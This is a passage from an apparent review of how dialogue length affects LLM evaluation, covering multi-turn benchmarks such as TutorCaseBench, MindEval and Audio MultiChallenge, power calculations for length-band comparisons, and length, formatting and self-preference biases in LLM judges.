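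*TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of chatbots as tutors for students with learning and behavioral difficulties, shows the smallest effect of length. Each dialogue normally has six turns, three by a tutor and three by a student, and ends with the student refusing to work, withdrawing or otherwise being hard to teach. The tested model writes only the tutor's next response or a longer-term plan, which succeeds if it meets at least one criterion drawn from published case studies.

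To check whether the six-turn format mattered, TutorCaseBench regenerated the dialogues for 130 student profiles with four and eight turns. Success rates were 45.8% at four turns, 46.6% at six and 46.8% at eight. The rankings of the 11 models correlated at 0.916 between four and six turns and at 0.911 between six and eight, where 1 would be an identical order. This means a model typically moved a little over one place, and some of that movement may come from the dialogues' new wording rather than their length. In an experiment with truncated medical consultations, by contrast, one model fell from first place to eighth.

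### One task spread over several messages

The largest drop comes from an experiment that varied when the model received the details of its task. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split 600 benchmark instructions into pieces. One is an arithmetic problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and some melt. Its five pieces start with the general question and then add one fact at a time.

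Fifteen models got each task in three versions. The full version was the original instruction in one message. The concatenated version was also one message, but with the instruction split into a list of pieces. In the gradually revealed version ("sharded" in the paper), a user simulated by GPT-4o-mini gave the first piece and then at most one more per message, and the model replied each time. The tasks were writing code, database queries and software commands, solving math problems, describing tables, and summarizing documents.

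The relative drop in scores from the full version to the gradually revealed one averaged 39% across models and tasks. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on code and from 26.5 to 13.3 on summaries. The drop on summaries is smaller in points but counts twice as much in the average, because it is about 50% of the original score, compared with about 25% for code.

Scores in the concatenated version averaged 95.1% of those in the full version, so the drop can't come mainly from information lost when the researchers split up the instructions, or from the choppier wording. But the gradually revealed version differs from the concatenated one in more than the number of turns. The model also receives the requirements later, and its early replies stay in the conversation.

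Revealing the task in pieces over several turns also gives the model more chances. On tasks with a right answer, the conversation ends when the model gives that answer or the user has no pieces left. The model can fail several times and still succeed, whereas the other versions allow one attempt, so the comparison may understate the drop in performance. Because success ends a conversation early, the researchers set only the maximum number of turns, and sorting the conversations by length would partly sort them by success.

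Most of the decline in performance came from less consistent scores. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. The 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction fell by 16% on average, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. An evaluator who runs each dialogue once will therefore get noisier scores for conversations of this kind than for single questions, and will need more conversations to get an equally precise average.

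Neergaard and colleagues object that this experiment did not isolate length, because it covered only six-turn conversations and did not compare several lengths or different kinds of content. They are right about the main experiment but overlook a smaller one in the same paper. Laban and colleagues split each of 31 instructions into between one and eight pieces and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models were much less reliable with two pieces than with one, and splitting the task further made no major difference.

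This smaller test supports the main point of the objection. The drop came almost entirely between one message and two. If each extra turn did harm, eight pieces should have been clearly worse than two. The test has few tasks and only two models, so it could have missed a gradual decline, but not one as large as the initial drop.

Another variation added a final message that restated every piece. On four of the tasks, the average scores were:

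| Version | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Gradually revealed | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Gradually revealed, then restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The restated version has one more turn than the gradually revealed one and scores 16 to 18 points higher, though the extra attempt may account for some of the gain. It still scores 14 to 18 points below the concatenated version, even though its last message contains all the same information, so the earlier conversation itself seems to lower the score. Laban and colleagues found that models often propose a complete solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too much on that first attempt.

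Training can reduce the drop in accuracy without reducing the number of turns. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models learned to ask for missing information before answering. Their accuracy on gradually revealed tasks rose by up to 60%, while the average number of turns stayed between 5.27 and 5.39 for every model, before and after training. Qwen2.5-7B's average conversation shrank from 1,693 tokens to 1,143, so a 1,500-token cutoff would classify it as long before training and short afterwards, even though the number of turns barely changed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, also attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models infer, rather than to a lack of ability.

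The drop disappears when the parts of the task don't depend on each other. Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate ten-sentence German documents, given either all at once or two sentences per turn. On a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 all at once and 42.1 turn by turn. GPT-4o scored 35.9 and 40.9, respectively.

Newer studies still find the drop. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), the performance gap between tasks given in full and tasks revealed gradually ranges from 0.137 for a model called Luna to 0.224 for Qwen, with Grok, GPT-4o and DeepSeek in between. The models that did best on the full tasks did not always lose the least. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extends the result to questions that require combining several facts. Letting the model look up documents improved its answers, but the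 average gap remained with every lookup method.

In Laban and colleagues' experiments, the strongest models lost about as large a share of their scores as the weakest, but stronger models may lose less on other tasks. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether models with access to images keep using evidence from earlier in a conversation as the state of the conversation changes. Its measure of degradation is 3.4% for GPT-5 and 11.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 43.1% to 100% for five open models.

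### Longer conversations scored as a whole

The experiments so far mostly score a single answer, but in *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) a judge rates entire therapy conversations. An LLM plays one of 50 patients, the tested model plays the clinician, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also one of the tested models, rates the conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. A normal conversation has 20 turns, counting each message as one turn, and takes a human about 20 minutes. The 12 tested models had average scores between 2.16 and 3.83.

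When Pombal and colleagues extended the conversations to 40 turns, scores fell considerably on all five criteria. They take this as a reason to doubt that current models perform consistently as the context grows, but the drop could have other causes. The psychologists on the team found that the simulated patients shared information quickly and accepted suggestions right away, so there may have been little left to discuss in the second half. The judge also marks clinicians down for repeating phrases or contradicting earlier statements, and both are more likely in 40 messages than in 20. Rating the two halves separately would help show whether the later replies were worse.

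Pombal and colleagues also changed the length of replies while keeping the number of turns at 20. By default, the models wrote more than ten sentences per message on average. When they were told to write fewer than four, the best score on each criterion fell, but the worst score and the mean rose. If the judge had simply given longer replies higher scores, all three would have fallen.

They then told the judge to lower its ratings if more than 10% of the clinician's messages had over four sentences. The overall scores for a selection of the models were:

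| | Usual judge, usual replies | Penalty for long replies, usual replies | Penalty for long replies, short replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.83 | 3.21 | 3.69 |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.76 | 3.20 | 3.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.68 | 3.06 | 3.76 |
| GPT-5 | 3.60 | 3.00 | 3.46 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.16 | 2.07 | 2.88 |
| Mean of all 12 | 3.21 | 2.78 | 3.31 |

Penalizing long replies lowered every score but left the top four in the same order. Adding a request for short replies changed the ranking, and GLM-4.6 dropped from second place to seventh. Writing good long replies and writing good short ones are evidently somewhat different skills. To learn how chatbots perform with short replies, an evaluator therefore has to request them, not just penalize long ones.

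*DialogueForge* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured how convincingly an LLM can play the human user. The chatbot was always GPT-4o mini, and a GPT-4o judge decided whether an AI seemed to have written the user's messages. A dialogue passed if the judge found no sign of this. The pass rate fell for every simulated user between 6 and 12 turns, with each message counted as one turn. In dialogues that began with messages from OpenAssistant, a public chat collection, it fell by 6 points for GPT-4o and by 46 for Llama-3.1-8B.

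Some fall is inevitable with this scoring rule, because one suspicious message is enough to fail a dialogue. If every message carried the same risk, doubling the length would square the pass rate. The last column shows what that would give:

| Simulated user | 6 turns | 12 turns | 6-turn rate squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 26.9% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 78.0% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
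| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.1% | 4.4% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 55.9% | 30.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.4% | 10.9% | 7.5% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 40.2% | 15.3% | 16.2% |

The three fine-tuned models, which had extra training on chat data, come within a point of the squared rate, so their later messages could be just as human as their earlier ones. A real person writes the opening message, so the number of simulated messages more than doubles, and a constant risk per message would predict a pass rate even lower than the squared rate. The two Llama models without the extra training fall well below the squared rate. Either their messages get less human or the judge applies a stricter standard as it reads on.

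In another test, Zhu and colleagues showed the judge each generated dialogue next to a real one. The changes from 6 to 12 turns were much smaller, ranging from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 5. They suggest that the comparison already lets the judge identify most simulated users in short dialogues, so extra turns help less. Spot the Bot, a related test with human judges, uses conversations cut at several lengths.

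### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the experiments define a turn differently and use different numbers of turns. The table gives each dialogue's length in single messages, including the reply that the judge scores.

| Experiment | Messages | What the extra turns contain | What counts for the score | Effect of more turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neergaard and colleagues | 2 to 42 | Rules, related talk or pressure | Last answer | Varies with content and model |
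| Laban and colleagues, test with one to eight pieces | 2 to 16 | Parts of the task | Answers to the task | Large drop from one piece to two, then little change |
| *TutorCaseBench* | 5 to 9 | Background to the student's behavior | Last response | Almost none |
| Pombal and colleagues | 20 and 40 | More therapy | Whole conversation | Lower |
| Zhu and colleagues | 6 and 12 | More messages from a simulated user | Any sign of AI in the dialogue | Lower |

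The longest TutorCaseBench dialogues have 9 messages, fewer than the 12 in the shortest multi-turn conversations of Neergaard and colleagues. Its stable scores are therefore good evidence that four, six and eight turns are interchangeable in that benchmark, but not that a tutor would do equally well after forty messages. The range of lengths tested can't explain all the differences between results, though, because the drop that Laban and colleagues found appears with only two user messages, and some models in the BoolQ experiment did better after 20 exchanges than after 5.

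A better explanation is whether later turns change the task. In the BoolQ experiment, the last message contains the whole question, and a model could ignore everything before it. In a TutorCaseBench dialogue, the last student message already shows the behavior that the tutor must respond to. But when a fourth requirement arrives, a model may need to rewrite a program that met the first three. It also has to discard its own earlier attempt, which isn't necessary in TutorCaseBench because another model wrote the tutor's earlier messages.

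Laban and colleagues expect the largest drops on tasks where the model must produce something new, the instructions contain several requirements, and each requirement can change the whole answer. Their translation test fits this expectation, as do the eight-turn conversations in *Language-encoded network topology enables large language models to reason about complex networks* (2026), where a model answers a series of questions about the same network. Qwen3-8B answered 84.8% of the graded questions correctly in the first four turns and 92.3% in the last four, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 58.9% to 65.2%. Accuracy dipped at some turns only because the questions there were harder.

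An evaluator who sorts dialogues only by number of turns groups a six-turn conversation spent revising one program with a conversation of six unrelated questions. Recording whether later messages change the task would let the evaluator compare similar dialogues.

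## Benchmarks that split their results by length afterwards

Most benchmarks don't fix the number of turns in advance. Researchers collect dialogues, score them, and then check whether short and long ones scored differently. This requires no new dialogues. But the short and long dialogues usually come from different users with different requests, so a gap in scores may have nothing to do with length. If no gap appears, there may be too few long dialogues to detect one.

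### A null result from 38 long conversations

For *AttuneBench*, 11 participants chatted with one of eight models and recorded how they felt, what the chatbot had done and which replies they preferred. Each of the 11 tested models then predicted these records from the same 200 conversations and received a composite score from 0 to 100. The tested models did not affect how long the conversations ran, so each length band contains the same conversations for every model.

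The conversations have 5 to 11 turns, counting a user message and its reply as one turn. The researchers put the 162 conversations of five or six turns in a short band and the other 38 in a long one. Mistral Large scored 1.30 points higher on the short band, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.18 points higher on the long band, and the other models' differences fell between these two. None of the differences was significant after correction for testing 11 models. The researchers conclude that length is roughly unrelated to model quality on this benchmark, but warn that the long band is small.

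A power calculation shows how much the small band matters. If scores have a standard deviation *σ* in both bands, the standard error of the gap between the band means is

SE = *σ* √(1/162 + 1/38) ≈ 0.18*σ*.

For a test at the usual 5% level to detect a real gap 80% of the time, the gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or about half a standard deviation. Correcting for 11 tests can raise this to two-thirds of a standard deviation. If the same 200 conversations had been split evenly between short and long, a gap of 0.40 standard deviations would have been enough before correction. Adding more short conversations would hardly help, because having only 38 long ones keeps the standard error above 0.16 standard deviations.

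Another result gives a rough idea of *σ* in points. When the researchers split the conversations at the median into easier and harder halves, each model scored about 8 to 14 points lower on the harder half. In a normal distribution, the means of the two halves are 1.6*σ* apart, so *σ* is probably at least 5 to 9 points. The smallest gap the test would reliably detect is then at least 2.5 to 4.4 points. Since the best and worst models are only 4.2 points apart overall, a model could drop several places on long conversations without the test detecting it.

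An evaluator comparing chatbots needs to know whether the score gap between short and long conversations differs between models. Opus 4.6 leads Mistral Large by 2.0 points on short conversations and 4.5 on long ones, but this difference may well be chance, since these two models have the most extreme of the 11 gaps. A more sensitive test would subtract one model's score from the other's on each conversation before comparing the length bands, which would remove much of the variation in difficulty.

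The 200 conversations are also not independent. Three participants supplied 128 of them, so the true standard error may be larger. If one of these participants tended to have longer conversations, the results for the long band would partly reflect how hard that person is to read.

*AttuneBench* did find a decline within conversations. Participants had answered yes/no questions about each reply, such as whether the chatbot asked a follow-up question, and the tested models predicted the answers. Average accuracy fell from 0.866 in the first third of a conversation to 0.832 in the last third. Accuracy fell for nine of the 11 models, although no single model's decline was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Comparing parts of the same conversation is more sensitive than comparing different conversations, because differences between participants and topics cancel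 out. But the test that pools all the models counts each conversation 11 times, once per model, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The two findings are compatible. In a six-turn conversation, the middle of the last third comes four turns after the middle of the first, so accuracy falls by about 0.0085 per turn. If it kept falling at that rate, a nine-turn conversation would average 0.013 lower than a six-turn one. This measure makes up about a sixth of the composite, so the composite would drop by 0.2 points, far too little for the test between bands to detect.

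The decline within conversations may not come from length either. The researchers suggest that topics drift or become more ambiguous. People also wrap up at the end of a conversation, whether it has five turns or eleven, and participants may have answered questions about the last turns less carefully.

### Turns, minutes of speech and reply length

The choice of unit can decide whether length seems to matter at all. Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025), in *Audio MultiChallenge*, tested spoken conversation with 452 recorded dialogues from 47 speakers. A tested model replies only to the last user message, and it passes if the reply meets every requirement that the speaker wrote for it. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed 54.65% of the tasks. The researchers looked at three measures of length:

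| Measure | Who determines it | Scores as length increases |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the dialogue (3 to 8) | The speaker and the model used for the recording | Roughly stable |
| Total user speech | The speaker | Lower for self-consistency and spoken corrections, slightly lower for memory, stable or higher for following earlier instructions |
| Average reply length | The tested model | Higher share of requirements met |

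Measuring length in turns gives different results from measuring it by the amount of speech, because a turn can be any length. Gosai and colleagues consider the amount of speech a better proxy for how much the model has to process. They measured it in seconds because the tested models use different audio tokenizers.

The evidence that pass rates fall as users speak for longer is weak for the longest conversations, because there are few of them. On tasks that test whether a model contradicts itself, the average pass rate fell from 33.3% with up to a minute of user speech to 20.0% with three to five minutes and 13.3% with more than five. The 13.3% represents 8 passes in 60 attempts, but those attempts came from 20 model configurations on only three conversations, so one unusually easy or hard conversation could move the average by up to 33 points. On spoken corrections, where users change their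 minds aloud, the pass rate fell from 17.5% at three to five minutes to 1.2% at five to eight and zero beyond that. The last two bands have only four and two conversations.

The drop from 33.3% to 20.0% is probably more reliable, since the shorter bands share the other 80 self-consistency tasks. The total of 83 comes from Scale AI's *AudioMultiChallenge* page. The paper's summary table gives 117, but its pass rates only fit 83. Scale AI's page summarizes the results as "Duration Drives Failure", which is too broad because instruction-following scores held steady or improved.

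The stable scores across turn counts also need careful interpretation, because every model received the same prepared history, made up of recordings of the user and written replies that reviewers had checked for errors. If each model had written its own earlier replies, the user's recorded follow-ups might no longer have made sense. A shared history also makes comparisons between models fair at every length. But it removes one of the main causes of failure in long conversations. Laban and colleagues found that models rely too much on their own early mistakes, and the prepared history contains none. The prepared replies even help models follow instructions, because they give models a correct pattern to copy. The results therefore measure how well a model continues an error-free conversation, which may be easier than sustaining a long one built on its own replies.

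The way the dialogues ended also limits what we can learn from the turn counts. The speakers talked to GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro and stopped once it failed in the intended way. If the risk of failure rose from 10% at the third turn to 50% at the eighth, recorded dialogues of every length would still end with a failure. The rising risk would change how many dialogues ended at each turn, but it would not necessarily affect the pass rates of the models tested later.

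The tested model controls reply length, unlike the other two measures. Models with longer average replies met more requirements, and the relation was roughly linear, even though some requirements penalize content that the user had ruled out. The checklist format may favor longer replies, as on *DistressBench*, but better models may also write more. Gosai and colleagues read replies from the Gemini models and attributed their high scores mainly to better understanding. Sorting the replies into length bands wouldn't settle the question, because the model itself determines how long they are.

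### Scores that become less accurate on long dialogues

A gap between length bands can also come from the scoring method. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) tested 23 automatic metrics, most of them small language models trained to rate dialogue. It measured each metric's accuracy by its correlation with human ratings. For the metrics that don't need a reference answer, it also grouped the rated samples by the length of the preceding conversation, in intervals of 10 (apparently messages).

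Many of these metrics became less accurate as conversations got longer, while three stayed about the same and three improved. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the metrics that declined were trained on shorter dialogues. Most of those metrics use BERT, an early language model that handles only limited context, while the ones that improved use GPT-2-style models.

The correlation between a metric called GRADE and human ratings was 0.57 on a dataset with two messages of context, 0.13 on one averaging 12 messages, and −0.08 on one averaging 27. If two chatbots differ in quality by half a standard deviation, and in nothing else that affects the metric, their metric scores will differ by about half the correlation, which is 0.28 standard deviations on the first dataset and 0.07 on the second. The chatbots would look almost equal on the longer dialogues despite the same difference in quality.

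Length may not be the whole explanation. The dataset with the longest dialogues also contains stronger chatbots, whose replies are harder to tell apart, and its human ratings cover whole dialogues rather than single replies. If the length groups pool all the datasets, as they seem to, the groups differ in more than length, which is a weakness of any split made afterwards.

LLM judges have largely replaced these metrics, but evaluators can still check a judge's accuracy in each duration band. The judge in *Audio MultiChallenge* agreed closely with human graders over all 1,712 requirements (0.87 after correction for chance). Calculating this agreement separately for each band would show whether the judge contributes to the decline.

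### What to ask of a table split by length

The first things to look for are the number of dialogues in each length band and a confidence interval for each score. If a band has only two dialogues and a model fails both, it scores zero, but that result is still compatible with a true pass rate of up to 78% at the 95% level. For a gap between bands, a confidence interval is more useful than a statement that the gap was not significant, because it shows how large the true gap could plausibly be.

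Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, report a much more informative null result. They tested whether a model's final reply follows formatting rules the user gave earlier in the conversation. Their 1,245 tasks, each checked by a program, include 177 or 178 at every length from 4 to 10 user messages. The pass rate rose by 0.53 points per extra message, with a standard error of 0.46. The 95% interval is −0.4 to 1.4 points, so a fall of more than about 2 points between 4 and 10 messages is unlikely.

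Even this result is limited because the earlier replies are fixed, as in *Audio MultiChallenge*. Xu and colleagues also kept a task only if a strong model could solve it within eight attempts, which may have removed the long conversations that had become too hard. The range of lengths is also narrow. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, has tasks of 12 to 76 turns, and Xu and colleagues cite a test in which accuracy fell over 50-turn conversations, and fell most when users kept adding rules.

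The mix of tasks in each band matters as much as their number. In *ComplexIF*, models passed 33.4% of the tasks with one rule, 20.5% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three. If the long conversations had contained more rules, as they probably do in ordinary use, a split by length would have shown a steep decline caused by the rules. A table should therefore report the types of task in each band or, as Gosai and colleagues do, separate results for each type. Otherwise, Simpson's paradox can make the overall scores misleading. It also helps to know whether the evaluators chose the boundaries before seeing the scores.

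Finally, a reader should check whether the same items appear in every band. *TutorCaseBench* came close by regenerating its dialogues for the same student profiles at each length. Matching items removes most differences in difficulty and gives a more precise estimate of the gap from a small sample. If evaluators scored 38 conversations at a short and a long length, and the paired scores had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the gap would be *σ* √(2 × 0.2/38), or about 0.10*σ*. The standard error for *AttuneBench*, which has 200 conversations but different ones in each band, is 0.18*σ*.

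## How length affects judges and combines with other biases

A judge's preference for long replies may be stronger when the judge is the same model as the chatbot, or weaker when the extra text is obvious padding. If the effect of length depends on such factors, which statisticians call an interaction, an evaluator who measures length bias with one judge and one kind of reply can't assume that the result holds for other judges or kinds of reply.

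### Interactions between biases

Suppose several LLM judges score replies from 1 to 5. Let *L* be a reply's length relative to the chatbot's usual length, counted in doublings, so that *L* is 0 for a usual reply, 1 for one twice as long and −1 for one half as long. Let *S* be 1 if the judge is the same model as the chatbot and 0 if it is an outside judge. A regression with a product term has the form

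score = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub>*L* + *β*<sub>2</sub>*S* + *β*<sub>3</sub>*LS* + error.

Here *β*<sub>1</sub> is the gain from doubling the length with an outside judge, *β*<sub>2</sub> is the judge's self-preference at the usual length, and *β*<sub>3</sub> is the interaction. If the four coefficients are 3.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an outside judge scores a reply of the usual length 3.0 and a reply twice as long 3.5, while the chatbot's own model scores them 3.3 and 4.0. An evaluator who subtracts 0.5 for length and 0.3 for self-preference still overrates the longer reply by 0.2.

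Interactions between biases are harder to measure than the biases themselves. If half the replies are long and half the judgments come from the chatbot's own model, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of either average effect. Detecting an interaction of the same size therefore takes four times as many judgments.

Two biases can also occur together without interacting. If a chatbot writes long replies full of headings and lists, and the judge favors both length and formatting, each raises the score without changing the other's effect. An evaluator who records only length will attribute both effects to length.

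### Self-preference in medical consultations

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues measured length bias and self-preference together. They used eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, as both clinicians and judges. Each clinician held one consultation in each of 200 scenarios from medical teaching cases, with Mistral Small playing the patient. The consultations ran for eight turns, four per speaker, and the researchers also made shorter versions by cutting them off after two, four and six turns.

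For each scenario and length, each judge saw all eight consultations in random order, without the models' names. It scored the clinician's messages on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked the consultations. This produced 6,400 judgments, with the same consultations at every length.

The main measure of self-preference, Answer Rank Bias, compares judges on the same text. If *r*<sub>*kqj*</sub> is the rank that judge *k* gives to model *j*'s consultation in scenario *q*, and *J* is the number of judges, it is

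*D*<sub>*jq*</sub> = (1/(*J* − 1)) Σ<sub>*k*≠*j*</sub> *r*<sub>*kqj*</sub> − *r*<sub>*jqj*</sub>.

If the seven outside judges rank a consultation fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +1. Writing well doesn't raise a model's bias score, because all the judges rank the same text. The results below are in places, and a positive number means the model ranked its own work closer to first than the outside judges did. The last row comes from a separate test in which the same models answered each of 620 questions from practicing doctors in a single message.

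| Text judged | Gain from doubling the length | Average self-preference | Change in self-preference from doubling the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 1.66 | 0.57 | +0.30 |
| 4 turns | 2.83 | 0.53 | +0.33 |
| 6 turns | 3.00 | 0.62 | +0.29 |
| 8 turns | 2.70 | 0.61 | +0.24 |
| Single answers | 1.31 | 1.22 | −0.54 |

The three columns of results correspond roughly to *β*<sub>1</sub>, *β*<sub>2</sub> and *β*<sub>3</sub>. Length has by far the largest effect in the consultations. The gain from doubling it is clearly larger at four turns than at two, where the judge sees only one clinician message, but the confidence intervals for four, six and eight turns overlap. All eight consultations in a comparison have the same number of turns, so the gain comes from writing more within those turns. The ranks can't show whether judges prefer consultations with more turns, because eight ranks average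 4.5 however many turns the consultations have.

Average self-preference did not clearly change with the number of turns (*p* = 0.17). The 95% intervals extend only about 0.08 places either side of each average, so a rise of more than about 0.15 places between two and eight turns is unlikely. But individual judges changed in opposite directions. Self-preference rose from 0.10 to 0.47 for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.77 to 1.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but fell from 1.05 to 0.65 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An evaluator who uses only one judge may therefore see self-preference change with the number of turns.

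The length of the turns did affect self-preference. If self-preference changes linearly with each doubling of length, it is 0.91 places for a six-turn consultation twice as long as the model's usual one and 0.33 places for one that is half as long. The direction reverses for single answers, with self-preference of 0.68 places for an answer twice as long as usual and 1.76 places for one that is half as long.

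The limited number of ranks may explain part of this reversal. Claude Opus 5's win rates and bias scores on the single answers imply that outside judges ranked its answers 2.01 on average, while its own judge ranked them 1.04. Its self-preference of 0.97 is almost as large as it could be, since no answer can rank above first. Every judge ranks longer answers higher, which leaves the model's own judge less room to raise them. In the consultations, however, self-preference grew with length despite this ceiling, which requires another explanation. Ansari and colleagues don't offer one that fits both tasks.

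### The same consultations at two and eight turns

Ansari and colleagues also report two simpler measures. Own-Answer Win Rate is the share of competing consultations that a judge ranks below the one from its own model. Answer Score Bias is the score that a model's own judge gives a text minus the average score from outside judges. These two measures and Answer Rank Bias can give conflicting results. On single answers, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own work 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, on a five-point scale, yet ranked it above 93.7% of the competing answers. A strict judge gives every answer low scores, so a negative score bias doesn't rule out self-preference.

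With eight candidates, a judge's average rank for its own model is 1 + 7 × (1 − win rate), and adding Answer Rank Bias gives the average rank from outside judges. For four of the models, the ranks work out as follows:

| Model | Own judge, 2 turns | Outside judges, 2 turns | Own judge, 8 turns | Outside judges, 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 2.9 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
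| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

Qwen 3.5 122B fell from first place at two turns to eighth at eight turns, although it finished only about a tenth of a place behind the other Qwen model. Its own judge lowered its rank slightly more than outside judges did, but still favored it by 0.41 places, as measured by Answer Rank Bias. Its win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, and that drop alone could be misread as the judge no longer favoring its own model.

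Ranks are relative, so Qwen 3.5 122B could have fallen because its rivals improved, even if it didn't become a worse clinician as the consultation went on. A model that puts most of its advice in the first message will also look better at two turns than one that starts by asking questions. Truncation ensures that each judge sees the same conversation at several lengths, but it also favors models that give useful content early.

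Doctors had not finished reviewing the consultations, so there is no independent standard of quality. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain from length reflects better medicine, whether the outside judges or a model's own judge ranked its work more accurately, and whether doctors would have put Qwen 3.5 122B first or last at either length. Each model held only one consultation per scenario, and each judge ranked each set once, so it is also unclear how much the results would vary if the study were repeated.

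### Padding, substance and formatting

One way to separate length from quality is to lengthen an answer without improving it. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, made 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but contained no new facts. In other pairs, the answers had identical content, but one used markdown (headings, lists and bold type) and the other was plain prose. A fair judge should call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one.

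| Judge | Bias toward the longer answer | Bias toward markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The direction of length bias therefore seems to depend on the judge, although Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 is a net difference of only six verdicts in 50 and may be chance. All five judges could recognize when a longer answer was better. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of pairs.

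Self-preference may also have affected this test. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longer versions, so the two Gemini judges may have favored their own family's style as well as the extra length. Self-preference can't explain Llama's score, which is the highest.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4 show how formatting can hide the direction of length bias. If longer replies contain more formatting, a regression of the score on length alone estimates

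*β*<sub>length</sub> + *δβ*<sub>format</sub>,

where *δ* is the extra formatting that comes with each unit of length. A judge that slightly dislikes length but strongly likes markdown can then appear to like length. User votes raise the same problem.

Fixing one bias can change another. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced Claude Sonnet 4's bias toward markdown from 0.68 to 0.49. Adding a list of criteria to that prompt and judging each pair in both orders raised it to 0.73. Soumik found no method that reduced length bias for all the judges. An evaluator needs to measure every bias again after any change to a judge's prompt.

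The kind of extra text also matters. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate answer in every pair with equal content but penalized answers padded with obvious filler. Such a judge rewards text that looks substantial, and token counts don't measure the difference between that text and filler. The size of the bias also varies a lot between tests. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias below 0.011 for all its judges, but they all used the same instructions for comparing pairs. Neither the large figures nor the small ones can be assumed to be typical of LLM judges.

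Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero and colleagues (2026), in *The Unreliable Judges*, tested whether long answers still score well when they are irrelevant. They compared six LLMs with 71 human experts as judges of written answers, then paired answers with the wrong questions. The LLM judges still gave high scores to long answers, but not to short ones. Length therefore interacted with relevance, which mattered much less for long answers. The result is also stronger evidence of length bias than a correlation between length and score, because the extra detail in an answer to a different question isn't useful. The experts' scores did not correlate with length.

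### Length bias that looks like self-preference

Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues also found that LLM judges strongly preferred AI-written answers, even though they couldn't reliably identify them. By directly altering the judges' internal activity, the researchers found that verbosity was a major cause of this preference, so an apparent bias toward AI writing can actually be a bias toward length.

Length bias is a particular problem for win rates, because a chatbot that writes long answers will often win with any judge that favors longer answers, including itself. Answer Rank Bias removes the part of this effect that all judges share, but not the part that differs between them. Suppose a chatbot's answers are twice as long as its competitors'. As a judge, the chatbot moves an answer up three places each time its length doubles, while the outside judges move it up two. The chatbot then has an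 Answer Rank Bias of +1, even if it has no preference for its own text.

Soumik's results suggest that judges do differ this much in how they react to length. An evaluator can check whether a judge also ranks other chatbots' long answers higher than outside judges do, in which case at least some of its apparent self-preference is a stronger preference for length. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) raises the broader concern that flaws in experimental design distort measurements of self-preference.

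Hiding the chatbots' names does little to prevent self-preference. On 200 of the single medical questions, self-preference averaged 1.24 ranking places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown, so the judges seem to respond to style or content. Giving judges scoring criteria doesn't remove it either. In Ansari and colleagues' data, it was 1.26 places without criteria and 1.22 with them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that it persists even when judges only check whether an answer meets a list of yes-or-no requirements.

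*Play Favorites* (2025) reports that judges also give higher ratings to other models in their family, so switching to a different judge from the same company may not help. It is safer to use judges from several families and report each judge's results separately, so that evaluators can see whether a chatbot's lead depends on one judge.

### Two opposite effects under one name

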